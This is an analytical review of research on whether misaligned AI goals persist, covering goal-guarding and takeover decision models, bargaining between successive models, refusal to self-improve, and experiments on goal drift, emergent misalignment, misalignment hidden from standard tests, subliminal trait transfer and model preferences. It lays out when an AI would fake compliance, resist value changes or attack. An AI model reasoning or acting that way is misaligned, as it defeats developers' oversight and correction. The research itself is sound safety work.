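Whether 2 percent is worth waiting for depends on what the model could get by pursuing its goal now. Carlsmith supposes that a model could make a dozen paperclips in training before its developers noticed and modified it, or 10⁷⁰ after a successful takeover. If it values every extra paperclip equally, it will choose the takeover even if it is very unlikely to succeed. But a model whose goal is to have at least one paperclip can achieve that goal almost completely now. A takeover would let it use a galaxy's worth of computers to keep checking that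 the paperclip exists, but that adds so little that even a small risk or drawback could deter it from trying.

The strategy therefore makes the most sense for a model with an ambitious, long-range goal and little to gain in the meantime. Carlsmith estimates about a 25 percent chance that, with current kinds of training, a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than people would perform well in substantial part to gain power later. He gives this estimate despite his doubts about goal-guarding, partly because a model might have other reasons to help a later model.

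### Bargaining with later versions

One such reason is that an early model could strike a bargain with a later one. The early model would help the later one gain power, and the later one would use part of that power for the early model's goal. The early goal then wouldn't have to survive in any system, as long as some system with power honoured the agreement. Carlsmith suggests that models whose goals keep changing during training could likewise agree to share any future gains among all those goals.

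The value of such a deal depends on what each version expects. If a paperclip maximiser is certain to become a staple maximiser, an equal split gets it half of what the later version gains, where it would otherwise get nothing. But suppose ten goals are equally likely to be in place when the AI gains power. An equal split then replaces the paperclip maximiser's one-in-ten chance of getting everything with a guaranteed tenth. If twice as many paperclips are exactly twice as good, it has no reason to prefer the deal. It would prefer the deal if the first paperclips mattered more than later ones, or if it thought its own goal had less than a one-in-ten chance of being in place then.

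The harder problem is making the later version keep its side of the deal. In the alliance Miller and colleagues describe, the paperclip and thumbtack maximisers could inspect each other's goals, but a model can't inspect a successor that doesn't exist yet. By the time the successor has power, it has already received the model's help and can refuse to give anything in return.

The situation resembles a puzzle in decision theory called Parfit's Hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take them to town only if the driver predicts that they will pay on arrival. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, but a traveller who would refuse never gets the ride. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently advanced AIs would follow a decision theory that tells them to pay in such cases. If so, a later model would reward an early model for helping it, and an early model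 that could predict this would help.

Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously but thinks Yudkowsky too quickly assumes that AIs could make such agreements. The early model would have to predict a more capable successor's choice well enough that the prediction depends on whether the successor will keep the agreement. If the two models existed at the same time, one might instead write a promise into its own network for the other to check. But it would need to know how to edit its weights, and the other how to read them. These abilities are more plausible in a vastly superhuman AI than in one only slightly more capable than people.

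Successive models need no bargain if they have similar goals anyway. A company might train them on similar data with similar methods, so that they all end up caring about the same data structure. An early model would then have a reason to help a later one even if it couldn't influence the later one's goals. Carlsmith considers this one of the most worrying possibilities, though he notes that different training could also make AIs' goals diverge more than people's do.

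An AI might instead care about having power in the future, whatever it wants by then, as people save for old age knowing that their tastes will change. Such an AI would not need its current goals to last. But wanting future power in this way is a rather specific goal, and Carlsmith sees no strong reason to expect training to produce it.

### Refusing to self-improve

An AI could decide not to build a successor if it can't be sure what goals the successor would have. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that most AIs capable of self-improvement would have good reason to avoid it. People fear creating a more capable AI because they don't know how to give it the right goals, and an AI that doesn't know how either should have the same fear. Salib, a law professor, applies Bostrom's idea of goal-content integrity to an AI's decision whether to improve itself.

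Copying the official objective into a successor may not help. If an AI's objective counts only the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with the same objective counts only its own, and the two compete for steel. Even if both have the same objective, they may learn to want other things. Suppose training rewards an AI for making paperclips, and it learns to value bending metal. A more capable successor might discover that casting paperclips is faster and learn to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure because the first AI never cared about paperclips as such.

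Salib cites a real example of this kind of mismatch. Researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them. It had learned to value collecting keys at least as much as opening chests.

An AI could try improving itself in small steps and undoing a step if its goals began to drift. Salib replies that a version whose goals had already changed would want to keep the new ones. So the AI would have to predict the drift just before it happened, which would probably require a detailed understanding of its own network.

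Whether an AI holds back also depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising that a successor might have different goals, and controlling the successor's goals. Salib thinks recognising the risk will come first. To improve itself deliberately, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue goals in unexpected ways. That understanding is nearly enough for it to see the danger. Controlling a successor's goals will probably come last, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with chosen goals.

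If an AI learned how to improve itself before it learned how to control its successor's goals, it would refuse to improve itself until it could do so safely. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way". If controlling a successor's goals turned out to be easier than improving AI, AIs could improve themselves safely. But people can already improve AI, so in that case they would probably soon know how to give it good goals too.

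### Would the risk really stop it?

Salib shows that self-improvement can be dangerous for an AI, but not that the danger outweighs the benefit. As with the paperclip upgrades, a large enough gain can justify some risk to the goal. Suppose a successor has probability s of sharing the AI's goal and could achieve m times as much as the AI. If a successor with a different goal is worth nothing to the AI, building a successor is worthwhile whenever s × m is greater than 1. If m is 10, s only needs to be above 10 percent.

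Critics also point out that some improvements hardly threaten an AI's goals, such as running the same program on more or faster processors. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk. But he thinks building it might require visible projects, such as a semiconductor factory, which people could stop, and that a large increase in speed alone might change what an AI cares about.

Another objection is that simple goals may be easier to pass on. If so, a paperclip maximiser would risk less by improving itself than an AI with a complicated concern for human welfare, and Salib's argument would apply more strongly to benevolent AIs than to dangerous ones. AIs that don't care about keeping their goals might also improve themselves first, while more cautious ones hold back.

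*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disagrees with Salib. It argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, but that they may not improve in ways people would like. This doesn't refute Salib's argument, because a more intelligent successor might use its intelligence to pursue different goals. To predict what a particular AI would do, we need at least rough values for s and m.

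### Developers build the successor anyway

An AI's refusal to improve itself matters less if its developers will replace it anyway. Salib acknowledges that people could develop superhuman AI without help from self-improving AIs. He suggests that AIs might coordinate to prevent this, but they would need considerable power over their developers to do so.

If an AI can't prevent its replacement, fear that its successor will have different goals could give it a reason to help build that successor rather than hold back. Suppose an AI can achieve 100 units of its goal if it keeps running, but thinks there is a 90 percent chance that developers will soon replace it with a system that has a different goal. Doing nothing is then worth an expected 10 units. Helping to design the replacement might give it a 30 percent chance of passing on its goal, which would be worth 30 units even if the new system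 were no more capable.

AI systems already do much of this work. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Its model Claude now writes over four-fifths of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, up from a few percent before the coding tool Claude Code was released in early 2025, according to company figures reported by Scientific American. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. It says "we are not there yet" and that this outcome is not inevitable.

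ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that by September 2026 leading laboratories were describing autonomous improvement as near. On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term for AI that helps researchers build its successors, a looser sense than Anthropic's. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists designing architectures, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging as some of the work involved. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, and Kavukcuoglu said people would continue to oversee the process.

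This is evidence against relying on reluctant AIs to slow progress. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI free to choose would want to improve itself, because developers direct these systems to work on their successors. Salib's argument covers only AIs that understand their own goals and act to protect them. He sets aside the possibility that people might use systems without that understanding to improve AI, though he calls it a serious danger. Current systems may not care whether their goals last, or they may care but be unable to act on it.

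### Cooperating with people

An AI that expects its goals to change might prefer a deal with people now to a fight later. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity. He argues that their decision depends on how the expected utility of cooperation compares with that of aggression, including the chance of failure. If p is the chance that aggression succeeds, the AI will fight when

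p × (value of success) + (1 − p) × (value of failure) > value of cooperation.

Suppose success is worth 100 to an AI, failure 0 and cooperation 20. The AI will fight only if its chance of winning is above 20 percent. An AI with a 15 percent chance would cooperate, so on this calculation people would face no risk of attack from it. Shulman's main point is that an AI that is less likely to win also has less motive to fight.

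Expected drift can change the decision in the same way. The paperclip maximiser can still try to seize power now, in two years or in four, but people also offer to give it steel immediately, worth 20 on the same scale, if it agrees never to try.

| Chance of losing the goal each year | Value of its best attempt | Value of cooperation | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90, in four years | 20 | Waits, then fights |
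| 20% | 37, in four years | 20 | Waits, then fights |
| 40% | 18, in two years | 20 | Cooperates |
| 70% | 10, now | 20 | Cooperates |

The AI accepts the offer in the last two rows because an immediate attack would probably fail. If its chance of success now were 30 percent instead of 10 percent, attacking immediately would be worth 30, and the AI would attack in both rows. So expected drift makes waiting less attractive, but whether the AI cooperates or attacks early depends on how strong it already is.

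The timing of delivery matters too. If people offered the AI a supply of steel over the next ten years, it would count on using only what arrived before its goal changed. To make later help worth as much, people would have to promise to make paperclips themselves, whatever the AI came to want, and the AI would have to believe them. If it thought they had only a 50 percent chance of keeping the promise, the offer would be worth 10, and at 40 percent drift it would go back to planning an attempt in two years. The AI would also have to give people some assurance that it wouldn't take the steel and attack anyway.

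Shulman suggests that people could reduce the risk by building AIs that need few resources to be satisfied, and by making credible commitments that narrow the gap between the rewards of cooperation and those of successful aggression. An AI that wants only one paperclip, for example, would be easy to satisfy. It would be much harder to satisfy an AI that values every paperclip equally and expects a successful takeover to yield 10⁷⁰ of them. Even if the chance that its goal survives and the takeover succeeds is one in a million, the attempt is worth 10⁶⁴ paperclips on average, far more than people could offer.

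None of this applies once an AI has decisive capability. An immediate attempt would then almost certainly succeed, so an AI that still expects its goals to change has a reason to act before they do.

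## Do the values of current models survive further training and long tasks?

Researchers have begun to test some of these ideas on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They give a model a goal or trait, put the model through a long task or more training, and measure how much of that goal or trait remains. The results apply only indirectly to far more capable systems. Developers still control the training of today's models, so the experiments mostly measure how easily people can change a system that can do little to stop them. The experiments also measure behaviour, but a model that often gives harmful answers may have no final goal that those answers serve.

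### Goals that come from a prompt

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. Each model's system prompt, the standing instructions it reads first, gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Some stocks suited this goal and others suited the competing goal of maximising profit, so each purchase showed which goal the model was following. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news stories and emails from unhappy stakeholders that favoured the competing goal, but no explicit instruction to switch.

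The drift score compares this run with one without pressure. If a model puts 80 percent of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60 percent under pressure, it scores 0.2. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. When the prompt was a simple instruction to maximise profit, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and the two more capable models, Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. When the goal was to cut emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt, in which the assigned goal was the model's "one and only goal", greatly reduced drift in every case.

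In a harder test, the model's instructions were to pursue profit first, as a means to cutting emissions later, and to switch once the fund reached a target. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, though some included 64 quarters of profit-seeking and more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text. All the models were worse at selling the stocks they already held than at buying the right new ones.

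Arike and colleagues designed this test to look for early signs of "intrinsification", in which a system comes to pursue an instrumental goal for its own sake. An AI that made money for some other purpose might end up wanting money itself, which would be value drift in the full sense. But they think the models were mainly copying their own earlier behaviour. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with equally long meaningless text, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

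*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the same kind of pressure, with a forceful prompt, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps, though the older GPT-4o mini still drifted.

The newer models did worse when they inherited a portfolio and the record of past decisions from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further in the same direction. Versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before answering usually recognised the assigned goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal. Results from a simulated emergency room, where models decided which patients to treat first, suggested that the effect of an inherited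 record depends heavily on the setting.

Menon and colleagues also tested the opposite problem, a model that keeps its old goal when it should switch to a new one. After a model had maximised profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models that kept the old goal had overlooked the new instructions or ignored them.

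In all these tests the goal was in the prompt and the model's weights didn't change, so deleting the record and starting again would have undone the drift. If these models have a final goal at all, it may be closer to following instructions than to making money or cutting emissions. In that case, a model that drifts may have misunderstood its instructions, much as Christiano's intent-aligned system might buy apples for someone who prefers oranges. The improvement from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.1 is some reason to expect more capable systems to stick to an assigned goal for longer. That would make them more useful, but it would also help a system with a dangerous goal carry out a long plan.

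### How easily does further training remove misalignment?

A trait trained into a model's weights is closer to the bad goals in the argument for catastrophe. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They took the finished GPT-4o model and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model then gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent before. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50 percent.

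Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear in the same way when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The team describes the behaviour as "diffuse, non-goal-directed", so it isn't clear whether these models had a dangerous goal or just a tendency to say and do harmful things. The experiment still gives researchers a harmful trait that they can produce at will and then try to remove.

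Early evidence suggested that misalignment was easy to train away. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 training steps, using about 120 examples, 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5 percent misaligned, but the resulting model was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

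Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network and found patterns of activity that resembled characters, including one they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad examples amplifies some of the worst. If so, a few good examples may be enough to bring back the usual character, and training would not have to remove a goal that the model pursues in everything it does. Wang and colleagues warn that their result covers only this kind of misalignment.

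Other researchers have found similar reversals in smaller models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) combined 12 kinds of misaligned training with 12 kinds of corrective training in Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Little misalignment remained after most kinds of corrective training, even when the correction had little to do with the original bad examples.

### Do the reversals last?

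Further training can also hide a trait from the usual tests. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. About 0.1 percent of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. The rate was 0.41 percent when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code, which resembled the insecure-code training.

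The gap was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time under the coding prompt, but less than 0.4 percent of the time without it. In another experiment, 20 percent of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but gave none to someone bored on a road trip.

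A model like this would pass developers' usual tests but fail Carlsmith's test of full alignment, which covers every physically possible input. One bad answer in 240 is very far from a plan to seize power. The larger problem is that developers who see a trait disappear from standard tests may wrongly conclude that training has removed it.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, try to explain why both alignment and misalignment are easy to reverse. They call the chance that a model gives an aligned answer S. In their analysis, new training examples pull S up or down, and a second effect, the rebound force, pushes the model away from its present habits. In the simplest case, with one question and one-word answers, the change in S from a small training step is

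ΔS = η × S(1 − S) × [(1 − S)B − SA + pull of the new examples].

Here η is the size of the step, A is the chance that two randomly chosen aligned answers are identical, and B is the same chance for misaligned answers. The rebound force is (1 − S)B − SA, and it pushes the model toward alignment when it is positive.

Suppose S is 0.1 and the model has ten equally likely aligned answers, so A is 0.1. If the model always gives the same misaligned answer, B is 1 and the rebound force is 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89. If it has ten equally likely misaligned answers, B is 0.1 and the force is 0.08. On this theory, misalignment from narrow, repetitive training should be much easier to reverse than misalignment from varied training.

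Huang and colleagues tested the corresponding prediction for alignment. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, safety training wore off faster when its examples were more alike. If the same is true of misalignment, experiments with a few thousand examples of insecure code may make a bad goal acquired over years of varied training seem easier to remove than it would be.

They also found that a trait can leave traces after it seems to be gone. They trained small models on misaligned examples, then on good ones until their scores were close to their starting level, and then on the misaligned examples again. The longer the first round, the faster the misalignment came back. Their models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and they say it is unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale.

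Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that a model's rapid realignment depended mostly on a difference in answer length. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples realigned the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. This doesn't show that length explains OpenAI's result with GPT-4o, but it is a reason to distrust very fast reversals until someone has checked for such differences.

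Some misalignment has been harder to remove. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested narrow further training on Qwen2.5-32B models that had become misaligned after training on three datasets. One kind of further training reduced the misalignment from two of the datasets but had no effect on misalignment from the third, which contained bad medical advice. According to the paper, such training works by restoring a skill that the bad examples had damaged, but the medical advice had improved that skill.

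In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), Llama 3.1 went through five rounds of misalignment and realignment. With one corrective dataset, the first realignment reduced its unsafety score from 0.74 to 0.63, but in later rounds neither kind of training changed the model much, and the score settled at about 0.77. So repeated retraining can leave a model's behaviour hard to change, possibly in a state its developers don't want.

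The effect of further training may also depend on model size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines training that makes a model's answers more consistent with one another. In models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, this training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people score a task) in 58 percent of runs. In models with 70 billion parameters, it never did, and reward hacking rose by an average of 23 percentage points. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, fell in the larger models. The paper suggests that larger models may exploit scoring flaws more coherently, which would make reward hacking more stable. The test included only ten runs for each kind of misalignment. But if the explanation is right, emergent misalignment could be a poor guide to how long more purposeful kinds of misbehaviour would last.

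In most of these experiments, researchers had created the fault themselves and knew what they were trying to correct. The models also weren't known to be faking compliance to keep their goals, so the results don't test the goal-guarding hypothesis. But they do count against the idea that a bad trait in a weak model will usually persist into a later, powerful model. Developers who notice such a trait can often suppress much of it, though they may have trouble telling whether it is gone.

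### Traits that pass from one model to another

A trait could also outlast the model that had it by spreading to other models. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) prompted a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences containing only numbers. They then trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on those sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

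Misalignment spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues generated number sequences with a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to about 10 percent of neutral questions. In another test, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned. Students trained on the remaining text gave misaligned answers about 8 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of teachers that were not misaligned.

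Cloud and colleagues prove that something like this should happen in any neural network if the student and teacher start with the same weights. Suppose the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount Δ, and let the matrix J describe how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is Δ·JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|², which is never negative. So a student that imitates the teacher on any subject moves at least slightly toward the teacher in general, except in rare cases where the overlap is exactly zero.

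The proof doesn't show that the effect will be large enough to notice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect in language models to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It notes that other researchers have found subliminal learning in the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, but that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. That makes it hard to know whether the explanation covers the GPT-4.1 results. Cloud and colleagues also found a related effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, so the general phenomenon isn't limited to language models.

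Traits generally failed to spread between models with different starting weights. They did spread between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because those two share a starting point. The need for shared starting weights limits how far subliminal learning could spread a dangerous goal. In Carlsmith's example of three successive models, the first could affect the second this way without knowing how to shape its goals, or even meaning to. But if the company built the third model from new weights, the goal probably wouldn't spread to it this way.

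The risk is more practical within a single line of models, because companies often have a model attempt many problems and then train it, or a later version, on the successful attempts. A fault that developers removed from one version might return through data that an earlier version wrote, even if every example looked harmless.

### Do larger models have firmer values?

The argument that agents protect their goals applies to systems with fairly coherent goals, and Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) think language models are moving toward having such goals. In *Utility Engineering*, they asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce each model's choices.

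Because models don't always give the same answer, each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time.

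This formula fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest, this happened in less than 1 percent of cases. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Mazeika and colleagues then added outcomes in which the model's preferences would later be reversed. If a model strongly prefers x to y, goal-content integrity suggests it should especially dislike a future in which it prefers y to x. Larger models showed more of this pattern. But the models were only choosing between descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say the results don't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

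The main criticism is that a preference in a questionnaire may not motivate a model to do anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They too found coherent preferences, which correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices set aside for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Other language models compared the work in pairs without being told which outcome the writer had been offered.

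| First prompt | Second prompt | How often judges preferred work from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Plea for special effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. A plea for effort improved the models' work, so they could have done better, and harmful outcomes made it worse, so they didn't simply ignore the stated outcomes. But offering them what they supposedly wanted made no detectable difference. This is what one would expect if they have no single fixed goal directing all their abilities, as nostalgebraist suspects of advanced AI.

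Mazeika and colleagues, however, found that when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 percent of the time. So the preferences may predict what a model will choose without affecting how hard it will work. A system that planned for years to bring about some outcome would need its preferences to guide both its choices and its effort.

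How researchers ask the questions can also affect the answers. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two studies that found such effects. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that scores for a model's cultural values vary greatly with the wording and format of the questions, and Shu and colleagues found that reversing the order of the options makes answers less consistent. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the results. This keeps a habit of choosing the first option from being mistaken for a real preference, but it doesn't remove every effect of wording.

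Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgments, such as how much a person would pay for a particular flight or hotel. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. This shows that a model can produce plausible valuations one at a time without having a consistent set of values behind them. It doesn't contradict Mazeika's findings about the models' own preferences, because these judgments were about someone else's.

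Even coherent preferences may not last through further training. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations the training hadn't covered. They also found that larger models tend to have similar preferences, and suspect this is because the models learn from much of the same text. This fits Carlsmith's worry that successive models might share goals even if none passed its goals on.

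Arike and colleagues note that some models have acted to avoid having their values changed, even when nobody told them to. Later work found that this behavior varied between models, and researchers disagree over whether it confirms the theory that capable agents protect their goals. Developers still choose the training data, hold the weights and can restore an earlier copy. A far more capable system might be able to take that control from them. If it could, the fact that developers can easily retrain current models would be weak evidence that they could change its goals.

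## Would reflection correct a bad goal?

An AI with a dangerous goal might examine it, decide it was bad and adopt a better one. People sometimes do this, as when someone who has given years to a political cause comes to think it was mistaken and leaves it. If very capable AIs reliably did the same, they would replace bad goals from training with safer ones. Requirement (c), that a system has a dangerous goal when it gains decisive capability, would then usually fail.

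Müller and Cannon think that anyone who expects an AI to escape human control should also expect it to be able to question its goals. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal, from general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask what is worth doing. A foot soldier only needs to find good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may choose to lose a battle to win the war.

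Müller and Cannon accept that any level of instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. But a chess program with superhuman skill threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to realise that the rest of the world affects its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In the usual story, this program can work out that it will lose if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but it never considers that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled reason why its reasoning should stop short of that thought.

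*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly criticizes paperclip scenarios as "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values.

### From coherence to ethics

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, describes a more detailed route from intelligence to good goals. He starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal exactly. An instruction to maximise paperclips doesn't settle whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that can never hold paper because the AI has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the AI has to learn what its goal is.

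It seems impossible for an AI to learn that its final goal is wrong. If it changes the goal because the goal fails by some further standard, then that standard was the real final goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume. He proposes that the AI look for the set of beliefs and goals that fit together best, and treat none as beyond revision. This coherence can guide the search without being a goal in the way that making paperclips is.

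His argument then runs as follows:

1. A coherent agent's plans have to hold together over time. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a woman, Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will care when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. A coherent agent would avoid such conflicts with its future self.
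2. Software can copy and divide itself, so an AI would see no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor that shares its goal.
3. The line is no sharper in the other direction. The AI's designers gave it its goal, so it should interpret the goal in the light of what they wanted. They wanted useful paperclips, which require people who have paper.
4. The designers' goals are connected with other people's in the same way. Making everyone's goals cohere is ethical reasoning, or close to it.

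The third step seems the weakest. An agent has a practical reason to care what its successors want, because their choices will affect whether it achieves its goal, but that reason doesn't apply to what its predecessors wanted. A woman may understand that her parents raised her to run the family shop and still not want to run it. An AI that was unsure what its goal meant might treat its designers' wishes as evidence, but only if it already wanted to get the goal right by their standards.

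Coherence alone doesn't rule out terrible goals either. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. An AI also may not need to reason its way to a complicated goal. Training changes a neural network's weights directly, and may leave the network with a complicated goal it has never thought about.

Petersen sees only about a 30 percent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. He also accepts that an AI might have a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making as many objects of one alloy, shape and size as possible, and that people would then be in serious trouble. Judging one final value against another seems to require a further standard, which Petersen (2020) still lists as an open problem in *Machines learning values*.

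### Häggström's four possibilities

A superintelligent AI would keep a bad goal only if it couldn't reflect on the goal, could reflect but wasn't inclined to, reflected but never revised the goal, or revised it but didn't act on the revision. Müller and Cannon find all four possibilities implausible, since people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, goes through the list and defends the third possibility, that the AI reflects but never revises its goal.

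He agrees that the AI would be able to reflect. A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, including ethical thinking.

It is less clear whether a superintelligence would use this ability. It would think about its instrumental goals all the time, since choosing good ones is part of being intelligent. People seem to question their final goals more than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligence would question its own even more. Häggström treats this as a wild extrapolation and says the answer may depend on how people design the AI.

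He mainly replies that reflection would rarely lead an AI to revise its goals. He relies on the reasoning behind goal-content integrity: a paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead will judge both goals by how many paperclips they lead to. He allows the same exceptions, such as a threat from a stronger AI.

He rules out the last possibility by defining an AI's goals as whatever it acts to achieve. On this view, an AI that wrote an essay against making paperclips but kept making them would not have revised its goal.

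Häggström also answers the objection that the Go program can't have certain thoughts. It can consider whether killing everyone has negative utility. But if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false, and a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

This shows that a bad goal is compatible with general intelligence, but not that the two usually go together, because the argument begins with an agent that has one definite final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström replied that an AI that switched for that reason had never been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes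 that an AI can have a stable final goal such as maximising paperclips.

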